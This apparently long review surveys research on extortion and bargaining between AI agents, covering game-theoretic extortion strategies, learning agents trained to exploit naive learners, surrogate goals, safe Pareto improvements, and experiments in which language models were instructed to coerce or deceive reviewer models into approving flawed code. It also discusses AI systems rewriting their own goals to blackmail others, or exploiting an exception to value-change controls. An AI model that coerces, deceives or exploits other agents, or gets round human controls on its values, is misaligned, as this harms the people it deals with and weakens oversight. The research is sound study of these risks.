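An agent that cannot read another's code can still learn from dealing with it repeatedly. Suppose the supplier in the running example makes its demand every month and cuts off that month's service whenever the target refuses. A target that tries both replies will find that refusing costs 30 and paying costs 10, so it will learn to pay. If instead the target always refuses and the supplier learns, the supplier will find that it loses 2 on each threat, so it will learn to stop making threats.

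In both cases the side that adapts gives in to the side that doesn't. If both adapt, the slower learner has the advantage. If a supplier gives up after five refusals, holding out costs the target 150, as much as 15 payments. Holding out is therefore worthwhile only if the target would otherwise face more than 15 demands. That threshold is higher if the supplier learns more slowly, because the target has to refuse more times before it gives up.

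### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Most research on this subject uses the prisoner's dilemma, played over many rounds by the same two players. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Theorists generally assumed that no simple strategy could force an opponent to accept an unfair share. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that such strategies exist. An extorter that uses one of them enforces the relation

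(extorter's average − 1) = *m* × (target's average − 1),

where 1 is the payoff from mutual defection and the extorter chooses the multiple *m*. It only has to remember the previous round. Here is one of their strategies for *m* = 3:

| Previous round | Extorter's payoff | Target's payoff | Gap | Extorter cooperates next with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 3 | 3 | −4 | 11/13 |
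| **Only the extorter cooperated** | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1/2 |
| **Only the target cooperated** | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| **Both defected** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The gap is the extorter's surplus (its payoff minus 1) minus three times the target's surplus. The probability in the last column is 1/26 of the gap added to 1 if the extorter has just cooperated, or to 0 if it has just defected. After mutual cooperation, for example, the gap is 2 − 3 × 2 = −4, so the probability is 1 − 4/26 = 11/13. Over many rounds the gap must average zero, because otherwise the extorter's rate of cooperation would keep rising or falling. The extorter's average surplus is therefore three times the target's, whatever the target does.

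The target scores highest by always cooperating. The extorter then cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds and defects in the other 4. The target averages 21/11, or about 1.91, and the extorter averages 41/11, or about 3.73, which matches the paper's figures. If the target always defects, both average 1.

A higher multiple earns the extorter more against a target that cooperates fully, but gives the target less reason to cooperate. With *m* = 5, the extorter scores 3.94 and the target scores 1.59. As *m* grows without limit, the extorter's score approaches 4.33 and the target's approaches 1, which the target could get by defecting.

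Press and Dyson simulated targets that changed their strategy in small steps, each raising the target's own score. All of them ended up giving the extorter its maximum score. A longer memory would not have helped, because against an opponent that remembers one round, any strategy with a longer memory does exactly as well as some strategy that also remembers only one round.

Whether this is extortion in the sense used so far depends on the default. If the default is mutual defection, the target gains from the arrangement, so the extorter is only driving a hard bargain. If it is mutual cooperation, the target loses 1.09 a round by yielding and 2 by refusing. The extorter gains 0.73 if the target yields and loses 2 if it refuses, so extortion beats cooperation only if the target yields more than 73% of the time, compared with 17% in the running example.

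### Players who refuse

The result assumes a target that improves its own score without considering that the extorter might also change its strategy. Press and Dyson say that a target that does consider this is in an ultimatum game. It can defect, reducing its own score by 0.91 a round and the extorter's by 2.73, in the hope that the extorter will lower its multiple. But if the extorter has fixed its strategy, defecting gains the target nothing. Understanding the strategy therefore helps the target only if the extorter responds to resistance.

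People often refuse to give in to extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program, without telling them what they were playing against. Half the students faced an extortionate program, and half faced a generous one that never aimed to earn more than its opponent. Against either kind, a student could expect to earn the most by cooperating in every round.

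The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7% against the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those playing the generous programs. The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. Against the program with a multiple of 3, a student who cooperated 10% less often lost 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents.

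*Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), which reports the opposite result, suggests that the students may have had too little time to learn that cooperating would earn them more. Hilbe and colleagues had already doubted this explanation, because the generous programs were just as hard to work out. Cooperation with the generous programs still rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten, compared with a rise from 30% to 40% for the extortionate ones. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses data on people playing such programs, also suggests that self-interested learning may not fully explain their behaviour. A sense of fairness may slow people in learning to give in to extortion, but not stop them.

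Extorters don't always become more cooperative when their opponents resist. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, some players could earn a €10 bonus for being more competitive. They did not become more cooperative when their opponents punished them by defecting. Without the bonus, they would have earned less than generous players did. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* gave one player more power over the game than its opponents. Powerful players who extorted averaged 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for those who did not, while the extorted opponents got 16.1.

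An AI agent could be built to resist extortion without any sense of fairness. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) describes "unbending" strategies, against which an extorter earns less the more it demands. One of them keeps the target's score twice as far below 3 as the extorter's. If the extorter plays fairly, with *m* = 1, both score 3. If it raises *m* to 2, its score falls to 2.33, and if it raises *m* to 3, its score falls to 2.2. An extorter that adjusts *m* to improve its own score will therefore end up playing fairly.

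Like other refusal policies, an unbending strategy does worse than yielding if the extorter never gives way. Against an extorter fixed at *m* = 3, the unbending target gets 1.4 instead of 1.91. When Chen and Fu let both sides adapt at various speeds, the target could still bring about fair play as long as it stayed somewhat unbending. In *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024), unbending players also kept extorters rare in simulated populations, however large a multiple the extorters demanded.

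### Agents that learn to extort

Press and Dyson derived their strategies mathematically, and machine-learning researchers have since built agents that discover similar ones through training. This is a form of opponent shaping, which means acting to steer what another agent learns to do. The usual victim is a naive learner, which adjusts its own strategy to raise its score while treating its opponent's strategy as fixed. Two naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting.

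LOLA, a method from 2018, calculates how an agent's choices will affect its opponent's next learning steps, which requires knowing how the opponent learns. M-FOS, from 2022, doesn't need that knowledge. It treats a long series of games as one large game, with the opponent learning between the individual games. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that both methods surprised their inventors. LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, and M-FOS agents rediscovered Press and Dyson's extortion.

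Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explained in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* how similar methods could produce such different results. Agents that could observe an opponent learning over many games learned to extort naive learners. When two of these extorters then trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both became cooperative. But when agents that could observe their opponents' learning trained only with each other from the start, they never got out of mutual defection, because without naive learners to observe, they couldn't discover that their actions changed what others learned.

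The same account explains why LOLA agents cooperated with each other when they looked only a few learning steps ahead, but did worse when they looked further ahead. Each then tried to extort the other, and both earned little.

Meulemans and colleagues also tested a game in which two players collect apples that grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Their agents got naive learners to do most of the cleaning. The naive learners still earned more than they did against agents trained by other methods, because the river stayed cleaner and the players attacked each other less.

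### From extortion to cooperation

In those experiments, some agents learned quickly and others observed them over a longer period. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues removed this division in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026). Each agent adapts to its opponent within a single game, much as a language model adapts to its prompt, and also changes gradually between games through training. The same agent can therefore be exploited as a quick learner and exploit others as a slow one.

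The agents played prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. In each round, both players scored 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 2 and the cooperator lost 1. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy, which cooperated with probabilities that depended on the previous round. The agents had to work out what they were facing from their opponents' moves.

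In the main version, each agent was a small neural network that learned to predict how a game would continue. It used these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds and favoured the moves that turned out better. Across 10 runs with different random seeds, the agents learned to cooperate with each other. Agents trained with A2C, a standard method that does not simulate future rounds, also learned to cooperate.

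To find out why, the researchers repeated the process in stages. They first trained an agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to identify its opponent during a game and switch to the best reply. They then froze this agent, so it still adapted within each game but no longer changed between games. Finally, they trained a new agent against it.

The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting the frozen agent's tendency to adapt, and got it to cooperate on unfair terms. In the main version, the extorter's average reward was about 0.9 per round, more than its victim's but slightly less than the 1 that each player would get from mutual cooperation. With A2C, the extorter averaged about 1.25.

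Finally, the researchers trained two extorters against each other. Within each game, each got the other to cooperate more, and training between games reinforced this until both cooperated. The result was less stable with A2C, where the agents fell back into mutual defection with some random seeds.

Two copies of the fixed strategy in the table above would eventually defect in the same round, and after that neither would ever cooperate again. The extorters in this experiment could get past mutual defection because both were still adapting.

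Two changes to the original set-up each led to mutual defection. In one, the researchers told each agent at the start of a game which fixed strategy it faced, or that it faced another learner. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies, so that agents trained only against another learner. In both cases, the agents no longer had to work out what their opponent was and adapt to it. Without that adaptation, they had nothing to exploit in each other, and the pressure that had produced cooperation disappeared.

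This suggests that the ability to adapt exposes an agent to extortion, and that the exposure can disappear when the other side can be extorted too. The previous section described a similar problem with prediction, where an agent that always made its best reply let its opponent choose the outcome. A target could protect itself by not adapting at all, but it would then play badly against most opponents and, in these experiments, would also lose the cooperation.

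The evidence comes from one game and from networks with a memory of 128 numbers. The game also involves no announced threats. An extorter punishes its target by defecting, which scores higher than cooperating in any single round, so punishing never lowers its score in that round. By contrast, the supplier in the running example loses 2 whenever it carries out its threat. The results therefore show how an agent can steer a learner, but give little evidence about whether the learner would believe a threat that would hurt the agent carrying it out.

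Equally skilled agents don't always cooperate either. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used training to discover DUOS, a learning rule that relies only on an agent's own experience. By the end of repeated prisoner's dilemmas between DUOS and a naive learner, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When the researchers stopped DUOS from changing its strategy after the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The exploitation therefore depended on DUOS changing its strategy as its opponent learned.

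Two copies of DUOS eventually cooperated in 99.8% of rounds, though training had rewarded copies for their average score, which favours cooperation. In Chicken, which is closer to extortion, DUOS played M-FOS and a related method called SHAPER. Both opponents drove straight, DUOS did not give way, and most rounds ended in a crash. M-FOS and SHAPER also scored lowest in Chicken against copies of themselves. Lee and colleagues suspect this is because the two had trained only against naive learners and had mainly learned to exploit them.

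An agent can learn to resist such treatment. The researchers repeatedly trained opponents to exploit DUOS and then trained DUOS against them. In matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, this lowered DUOS's exploitability score from 0.376 to 0.144.

### Language-model agents

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model could shape what another learned. Both models were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. One was a naive learner that updated itself after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, saw a running count of past outcomes and updated itself only after five games, so its training could reward it for influencing what its opponent learned.

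Two naive learners playing the prisoner's dilemma ended up defecting and earned 1 each. When a naive learner played against a shaper, it averaged 0.10 and the shaper averaged 3.96. A lone defector earned about 4 in this version of the game instead of 5, and with those payoffs none of Press and Dyson's extortion strategies could have earned as much as the shaper. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while, which kept its opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it again. An ordinary learner given a similar summary of past rounds did not learn to do this.

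A target facing Press and Dyson's extorter gains something by yielding, but this naive learner ended up with less than the payoff of 1 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. A simple rule to stop cooperating whenever its average payoff fell below 1 would have prevented most of the loss.

In Chicken, two naive learners averaged 2 each, and either was equally likely to come out ahead. A shaper always came out ahead, averaging 2.98 to its opponent's 1.01. Shaping helped both sides in the stag hunt, where two players do best by cooperating but play safe if they doubt each other. It raised the average payoff for both from 1.30 to 3.96.

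Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only this small model, which could choose between two moves but could not talk to its opponent. They do not know whether larger models would be easier or harder to shape. They warn that an agent that keeps training on records of its own dealings could be vulnerable even to opponents with no access to its internals.

Many deployed language models do not update themselves in this way, but they adapt within a conversation. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) found that models playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma detected an opponent's change of strategy within a few rounds and responded to it. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 inferred that its opponent would cooperate whatever happened, and then became much more likely to defect.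 The same kind of adaptation made the frozen agent of Weis and colleagues exploitable, although neither of these two experiments trained an opponent to exploit the models' adaptation.

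## Surrogate goals and the redirection of threats

Good reasoning, prediction and learning can all make a target less likely to face a threat, but they don't reduce the harm if an extorter carries one out anyway. A surrogate goal might reduce that harm. It is an extra goal that designers give an agent, hoping that extorters will threaten that goal instead of anything that matters to the agent's principal (the person or organisation it works for). The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Baumann coined the term a year later in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

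### How the redirection works

In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can demand money by threatening to kill her. She changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If Bob believes this, he can threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, because the sphere now seems terrible to her. But if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he only makes a harmless sphere.

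People can rarely change what they care about in this way, but the designers of an AI system might be able to. Suppose the target in the running example is an AI agent that buys computing time for a company. The company makes the agent care as much about the supplier burning 2 of its own money as about losing the service. The supplier can now threaten to burn the money unless the agent pays 10. The agent treats this as a loss of 30, so it is exactly as likely to pay as before. If it pays half the time, the results are:

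| | Threat to cut off the service | Threat to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier, if the agent pays** | 10 | 10 |
| **Supplier, if the agent refuses** | −2 | −2 |
| **Company, if the agent pays** | −10 | −10 |
| **Company, if the agent refuses** | −30 | 0 |
| **Supplier's average** | 4 | 4 |
| **Company's average** | −20 | −5 |

The company still loses 10 whenever the agent pays, and the supplier still profits from threats if the agent pays more than one time in six. Baumann stresses that the method solves only part of the problem, but it works alongside other defences. An agent that refuses every threat will sometimes meet an extorter that wrongly expects it to pay. The company then loses 30 if the supplier threatened the service, and nothing if it threatened to burn money.

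If both threats cost the same to carry out, the supplier has no reason to prefer the harmless one. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests making it slightly cheaper. If the agent treats the burning of 1.9 like the loss of the service, the supplier saves 0.1 each time the agent refuses. But this also makes threats slightly more attractive, because they are now profitable if the agent yields 16.0% of the time instead of 16.7%.

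Another option is to make the agent a little less willing to yield to threats against the service. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* that an extorter that overlooks the surrogate goal will then face a more stubborn agent, which the principal may not want.

### Choosing the surrogate

A surrogate goal shouldn't distract the agent from its ordinary work. Baumann chose such a specific sphere because one almost never turns up by accident. The goal could also stay inactive until somebody makes a threat, but the agent would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which is difficult.

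The surrogate goal should also be unrelated to the principal's real interests. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, Bob could target both that goal and her real interest in staying alive with a single death threat. Even with an unrelated surrogate, Bob might threaten to kill her as well as to make the sphere, for more pressure. Baumann suggests letting the harm grow with the size of the sphere, so that an extorter who wants to apply more pressure can threaten to make a bigger sphere.

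The hardest requirement is to keep threats about as attractive to extorters as before. If new mines made platinum cheap and the surrogate threat cost only 0.5 to carry out, a supplier would profit from threatening even agents that pay only one time in 20. If platinum became scarce, extorters would go back to threatening the real goal. A threat to burn money largely avoids this problem, because it always costs the extorter the amount burnt.

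Baumann warns that if an agent adopts a surrogate goal that makes extortion less profitable, extorters might punish the agent by targeting what it originally cared about. He suggests adopting a neutral surrogate before trying tougher defences, so that any punishment for those defences falls on the surrogate.

Surrogates also create complications when many agents adopt them. A threat to kill Alice also puts pressure on her relatives. If each relative has chosen a different surrogate, Bob may find it more efficient to threaten Alice's life than to threaten each relative separately. If people with different interests share a surrogate, a threat meant for one of them may cost the others money too. Baumann proposes that similar goals have similar surrogates, but he doesn't know how agents would coordinate on this.

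### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) developed the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, which studies people who send representatives to play a game for them. The paper gives examples where these people can change their instructions so that nobody ends up worse off, without having to estimate how the representatives would play. Finding such a change can be computationally hard.

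For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Both would avoid the damage of war.

Surrogate goals work in a similar way. If the agent pays, the supplier and the company get the same as under the original threat. If it refuses, the supplier loses 1.9 instead of 2, and the company loses nothing instead of 30. Neither is worse off, however often the agent pays. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls the improvement approximate because the supplier could demand slightly more if it loses less by carrying out a threat.

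The two sides also don't have to agree on what is fair. The Center imagines two AI systems negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share of the successor's values, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. They could keep these demands but agree that, if they clash, each will try to seize control without using the device. A clash would be just as likely, but less destructive.

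### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow a surrogate goal of preventing extorters from burning their own money. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, models from 2023 and 2024.

The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with help from GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of money. Each scenario also had a pointless version, in which the threat, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas, affected neither the target's real interests nor the surrogate goal.

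The researchers compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** The model's instructions explained surrogate goals and told it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained GPT-3.5 to respond to surrogate threats as it, or GPT-4, responded to ordinary ones. In each version they used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
- **Three steps.** A program asked the model whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat. If it did, the program asked the model, in a new conversation, to rewrite it as the matching ordinary threat. In another new conversation, the model responded to the rewritten threat.
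- **Three steps with trained translation.** This worked in the same way, but used a version of GPT-3.5 trained to do the rewriting.

The separate conversations matter because a model may be less likely to yield if its context shows that the threat is a surrogate and that refusing won't really hurt its user.

The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat to estimate how often the model yielded. For each scenario, they compared how often the model yielded to the ordinary threat before the change with how often it yielded to the surrogate threat afterwards. They squared the difference and averaged the results across scenarios. With so few samples, even identical behaviour would appear to differ. If the true rate was 50% both times, the squared difference would average 0.025 by chance, as much as a real gap of 16 percentage points would produce. The researchers corrected for this, so their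 estimates could fall slightly below zero.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, and the three-step method was a close second. Simple prompting did much worse. The ranking was the same for every model, although GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, leaving results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Training GPT-3.5 on its own responses worked better than training it on GPT-4's.

The three-step method had the fewest side effects. The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons other than a threat, such as a bush fire. The three-step method changed the models' choices in these scenarios by about 1 to 5 percentage points. Simple prompting changed them by just over 5 points if the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10 if it did not. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points.

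Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, did not make models yield more to pointless threats, and had little or no effect on scores in tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Prompting was less reliable. It made Claude 3 Opus score much lower on some of these tests, mostly because the model more often refused to answer, but it did not lower GPT-4's scores.

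In preliminary tests without a surrogate goal, some models seemed inclined never to yield to threats. A surrogate goal is trivial to implement in such a model, because it only has to refuse surrogate threats too. Other models yielded to pointless threats, and even strong models often did so as readily as to real threats. The researchers suspect that the models had rarely seen a pointless threat in their training data. Even someone who threatens to bake nine loaves of very salty bread probably has reason to think the target would mind.

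A model that yields to pointless threats is easy to exploit, since an extorter can pick one that takes almost no effort to carry out. The researchers therefore rewrote the prompts before the main experiment to tell the models that yielding is sometimes rational, that they should always yield to highly effective threats, and that they should ignore pointless ones. These instructions partly explain how often the models yielded in the main experiment.

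The experiment shows that an AI agent can treat a harmless threat much as it treats a harmful one. It didn't include an extorter choosing between the two threats, so it doesn't show that extorters would choose the harmless one. The models could only yield or refuse, whereas a real company might respond to hostile advertising with advertising of its own, and it isn't clear what the matching response to burnt money would be. Newer models are better at following complicated instructions, so simple prompting may be more effective today.

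### Whether extorters would use the surrogate

An extorter will threaten the surrogate only if it believes the agent cares about the surrogate. If Bob thinks Alice is pretending to care about the sphere, he will threaten her life as before. She still values her life, so she is no worse off than if she had never adopted the surrogate. But once she has adopted it, she has a reason to hide that, because revealing it invites threats. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce such a change before making it. Developers could also build the goal into an AI system from the start, and extorters might be able to verify it by simulating the system.

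The three-step method may be easier to check than fine-tuning, because anyone who can see the program can see the translation step, while fine-tuning changes numbers inside the model that are hard to interpret. Agents might also rely on promises that others can check afterwards. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld) studies which safe Pareto improvements such promises make possible.

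Some extorters may ignore the surrogate even if they believe the target cares about it. In the earlier example, a target that always refused lost 600 to 20 extorters that made threats whatever its policy was. If all 20 threatened the surrogate instead, the target's principal would lose nothing. If five of them still threatened the real goal, the principal would lose 150. An extorter that ignores refusals might still choose the surrogate to save money on carrying out its threat, or to stay within the law, since making a platinum sphere is legal and killing someone is not. But an extorter that wants a reputation for ruthlessness, or wants to hurt the principal, gains little from a threat that does the principal no harm.

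### Bargaining harder because conflict is cheaper

Once the supplier threatens only to burn money, the company would like its agent to refuse every time, because paying costs the company 10 and refusing costs it nothing. But the redirection fails if the agent refuses too often. Suppose the agent pays half the time when the supplier threatens the service, but only one time in ten when the supplier threatens to burn money. On average, the supplier then gains 4 by threatening the service and loses 0.8 by threatening to burn money, so it threatens the service.

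An agent that expects conflict to be less harmful may demand more, which the Center on Long-Term Risk compares to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. The other side may refuse to take part in a safe Pareto improvement if it thinks doing so will encourage greater demands. The Center describes two conditions that might reassure it. One is that the agent makes the same demands as it would if the other side had not taken part. The other is that the agent makes the same demands as it would if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part.

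The second condition can be stricter. An agent might demand 60% of a resource whether or not its opponent takes part, even though it would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the opponent would not take part. It meets the first condition but not the second, because it raised its demand in the hope that conflict would be less damaging. Researchers disagree about whether the second condition is necessary.

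One way to avoid inflated demands is to give the agent its surrogate goal first and then let it decide how to bargain. The agent then wants to prevent the surrogate harm, so it has no reason to take conflict less seriously. But the principal still knows that the surrogate harm doesn't really matter. Oesterheld has warned that principals might train their AI systems differently for years beforehand because they expect to use surrogate goals.

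### Agreeing on an improvement

Even if a change would benefit everyone, each agent has to decide whether to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that bargain through programs that can read each other's code.

In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. Each principal values their own favourite time at 3 and the other's favourite at 1. A third time is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different times, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing. Each assistant may insist on its principal's favourite because it expects the other to give way. A renegotiation program insists just as firmly but adds a fallback. If the demands clash and the other program offers the same fallback, both accept the third time.

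Adding the fallback changes the result only when the two sides would otherwise have clashed, and then both gain. An agent therefore loses nothing by adding it, as long as others don't respond by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents are certain that others won't do so. They argue that punishing an agent for its fallback would usually be pointless.

Agents may still disagree about which fallback to use. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a plainer account of the same work, illustrates this with the lottery over territory. One country might accept only a lottery that reflects its chance of winning a war, while the other insists on even odds. If neither gives way, they go to war.

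DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a partial solution. Each program lists several fallbacks it would accept, and if any appear on both lists, the programs use one of those. Each program can also change its list depending on the other program, because otherwise an agent that added a modest fallback could miss a better deal with a more generous opponent.

Under their assumptions, each agent ends up with at least as much as it would get from its least favourite efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no agent could do better without another doing worse. Suppose two countries are dividing territory worth 100, and each would lose 50 in a war. Each country's least favourite efficient outcome is giving up all the territory and getting 0. The countries may still fail to agree, but each would end up with at least 0 instead of losing 50. Offering this fallback doesn't reward the other side for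 holding out, because the other side would get no more than if it had conceded everything.

The result is less reassuring for extortion. In the running example, the supplier's least favourite efficient outcome is to make no threat, and the target's is to pay. If they clash, the guarantee limits the target's loss to 10 and the supplier's to 0. For instance, the target might destroy the 10 it refused to hand over. Both would prefer this to a carried-out threat, but the supplier would no longer lose anything when the target refused, so it could profit from threatening any target that ever pays. The target should therefore accept this fallback only if it doesn't lead the supplier to make more threats. A surrogate goal avoids this problem because the supplier still loses about 2 when the target refuses.

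The proof also assumes that agents commit independently, know each other's payoffs and can fully verify each other's programs. The Center on Long-Term Risk says one of the paper's algorithms needs revision because it offers its fallback to agents that bargain more aggressively. The Center also notes that agents might choose their demands using rough information, such as whether an opponent uses these methods. An agent might then bargain harder against everyone who offers a fallback, which would violate the assumption about punishment.

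### Agents that change their own goals

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that a highly capable AI system could also change its own goals, either to resist blackmail or to blackmail others.

In the running example, the target could make itself dislike giving in as much as it would dislike losing 25. Paying would then feel like a loss of 35, which is worse than the 30 it would lose by refusing. The supplier could make itself value punishing those who refuse at 3. Carrying out the threat would then leave it 1 better off by its new goals, so the threat would be believable. If neither knew about the other's change, the target would refuse and the supplier would carry out the threat.

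Miller and colleagues expect an agent to change its goals only if it cares how others treat it, others can at least partly see the change, and the change serves its old goals. A system powerful enough to ignore everyone else would have no reason to change its goals. Equally matched systems struggling to survive might each give up almost everything they originally valued to gain an advantage over the others.

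They also describe something close to a surrogate goal. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible expects to meet enemies, so it publicly makes itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal. Baumann considers this kind of surrogate, where carrying out the threat would please the principal, but he thinks it is especially likely to go wrong.

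Others may suspect that such a change is temporary. Miller and colleagues suggest that a system could hide a virus in its own code that later restores its old goals. In a related objection to surrogate goals, Yudkowsky argues that once Alice truly cares about the platinum sphere, she has a reason to protect it with another surrogate, or to remove the goal so that nobody can use it against her. Baumann replies that Alice could also make herself want to keep her new goals. An updateless agent might not need to change its goals, because it will respond to threats against the sphere as if they were serious if that is the best policy for its original goals.

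### Whether capable agents would adopt these methods

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special help, because everyone benefits from them, but it doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. More generally capable systems may still not reason carefully about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. The Center has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these methods, even with substantial background.

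Early decisions could also rule out these methods before anyone understands them. An AI system, or the people in charge of it, might make a crude commitment that leaves no room for a fallback. Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments, so a system that recognized their value after making such commitments might be too late to use them.

A safety rule could have the same effect. To keep an AI system under control, developers might forbid it to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give that approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot reach any humans, and thinks this would add little risk. Even so, developers would have to trust the system to recognise a genuine surrogate goal and not to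 use the exception as an excuse for other changes.

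## How language models behave when threatened and when threatening

Researchers have tested language models both making and receiving threats. The models seldom gave in to open threats, but it is hard to tell whether they refused for strategic reasons, because of their training, or because their prompts assigned them a tough role.

### Threats from one AI agent to another

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Inter-Agent Influence*, instructing one model to get its way with another through coercion and, in separate runs, through persuasion or deception. Six models played the extorter: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6. The targets were Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model from Google.

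In three settings, the target was a reviewer deciding whether to approve flawed work, such as a program with a security weakness. The extorter had tools to punish the reviewer, for instance by reporting it for causing delays, and to get a named employee into trouble. The reviewer saw an alert whenever the extorter used one of these tools, so it had reason to believe the threats.

Instructing a model to coerce the reviewer raised the approval rate by 5.7 percentage points on average, compared with 18.9 for persuasion and 31.2 for deception. The rise from coercion may be partly due to the experiment's design, because an extorter could keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended with the reviewer's first decision.

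The extorters expressed a threat in about 6,600 runs, and the reviewers approved the work in 14% of them. Reviewers named the coercion in 80% of their rejections and wrote in 77% that it had no bearing on their decision. Sonnet 4.6 did both in almost every rejection, while GPT-5.4 mini named the coercion in 60% and wrote that it had no bearing in 53%. No reviewer gave a threat as its reason for approving. Opus 4.6 almost never threatened a reviewer, yet it won approval in 18% of runs, as often as Kimi K2.6, which threatened in 98%.

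Smith and colleagues offer two explanations for this. The extorters nearly always argued their case as well, so the arguments alone may have won the approvals. Or the reviewers may have given in to the threats and used the arguments as a respectable excuse, in which case their stated reasons would not reveal the threats' influence. In the code reviews, the reviewer also had a written policy of disregarding business pressure and consequences for the organisation. This was in effect a refusal policy from its principal, which the reviewer only had to follow.

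In a fourth setting, two assistants negotiated a meeting time. The extorter scored 1 for its preferred time, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a costly one or no meeting. It got its preferred time in 2.7% of runs without special instructions and in 53.5% of runs when told to coerce. But another 44.7% of the coercion runs ended with no meeting, which was worse for both sides. The coercion runs allowed fewer turns, so some that ended without a meeting might have reached a deal with more turns. The table gives the change in the extorter's average score.

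| Extorter | Against Sonnet 4.6 | Against Gemma 4 31B | Against GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | −0.35 | +0.40 | +0.33 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | −0.32 | +0.43 | +0.34 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | −0.50 | +0.20 | −0.12 |
| **GPT-5.4** | −0.13 | +0.48 | +0.45 |
| **Grok 4.20** | −0.50 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| **Kimi K2.6** | −0.29 | +0.50 | +0.33 |

Two of these changes, GPT-5.4's against Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini's against GPT-5.4 mini, are small enough to be chance. Every other extorter did worse against Sonnet 4.6 when it used coercion. Gemini and Grok each scored 0.5 against it in every ordinary run and 0 in every run with coercion. Sonnet 4.6 tended to offer a compromise, the extorter held out for more, and the talks failed. An extorter that learned from these results would stop coercing Sonnet 4.6 but keep coercing most of the other models.

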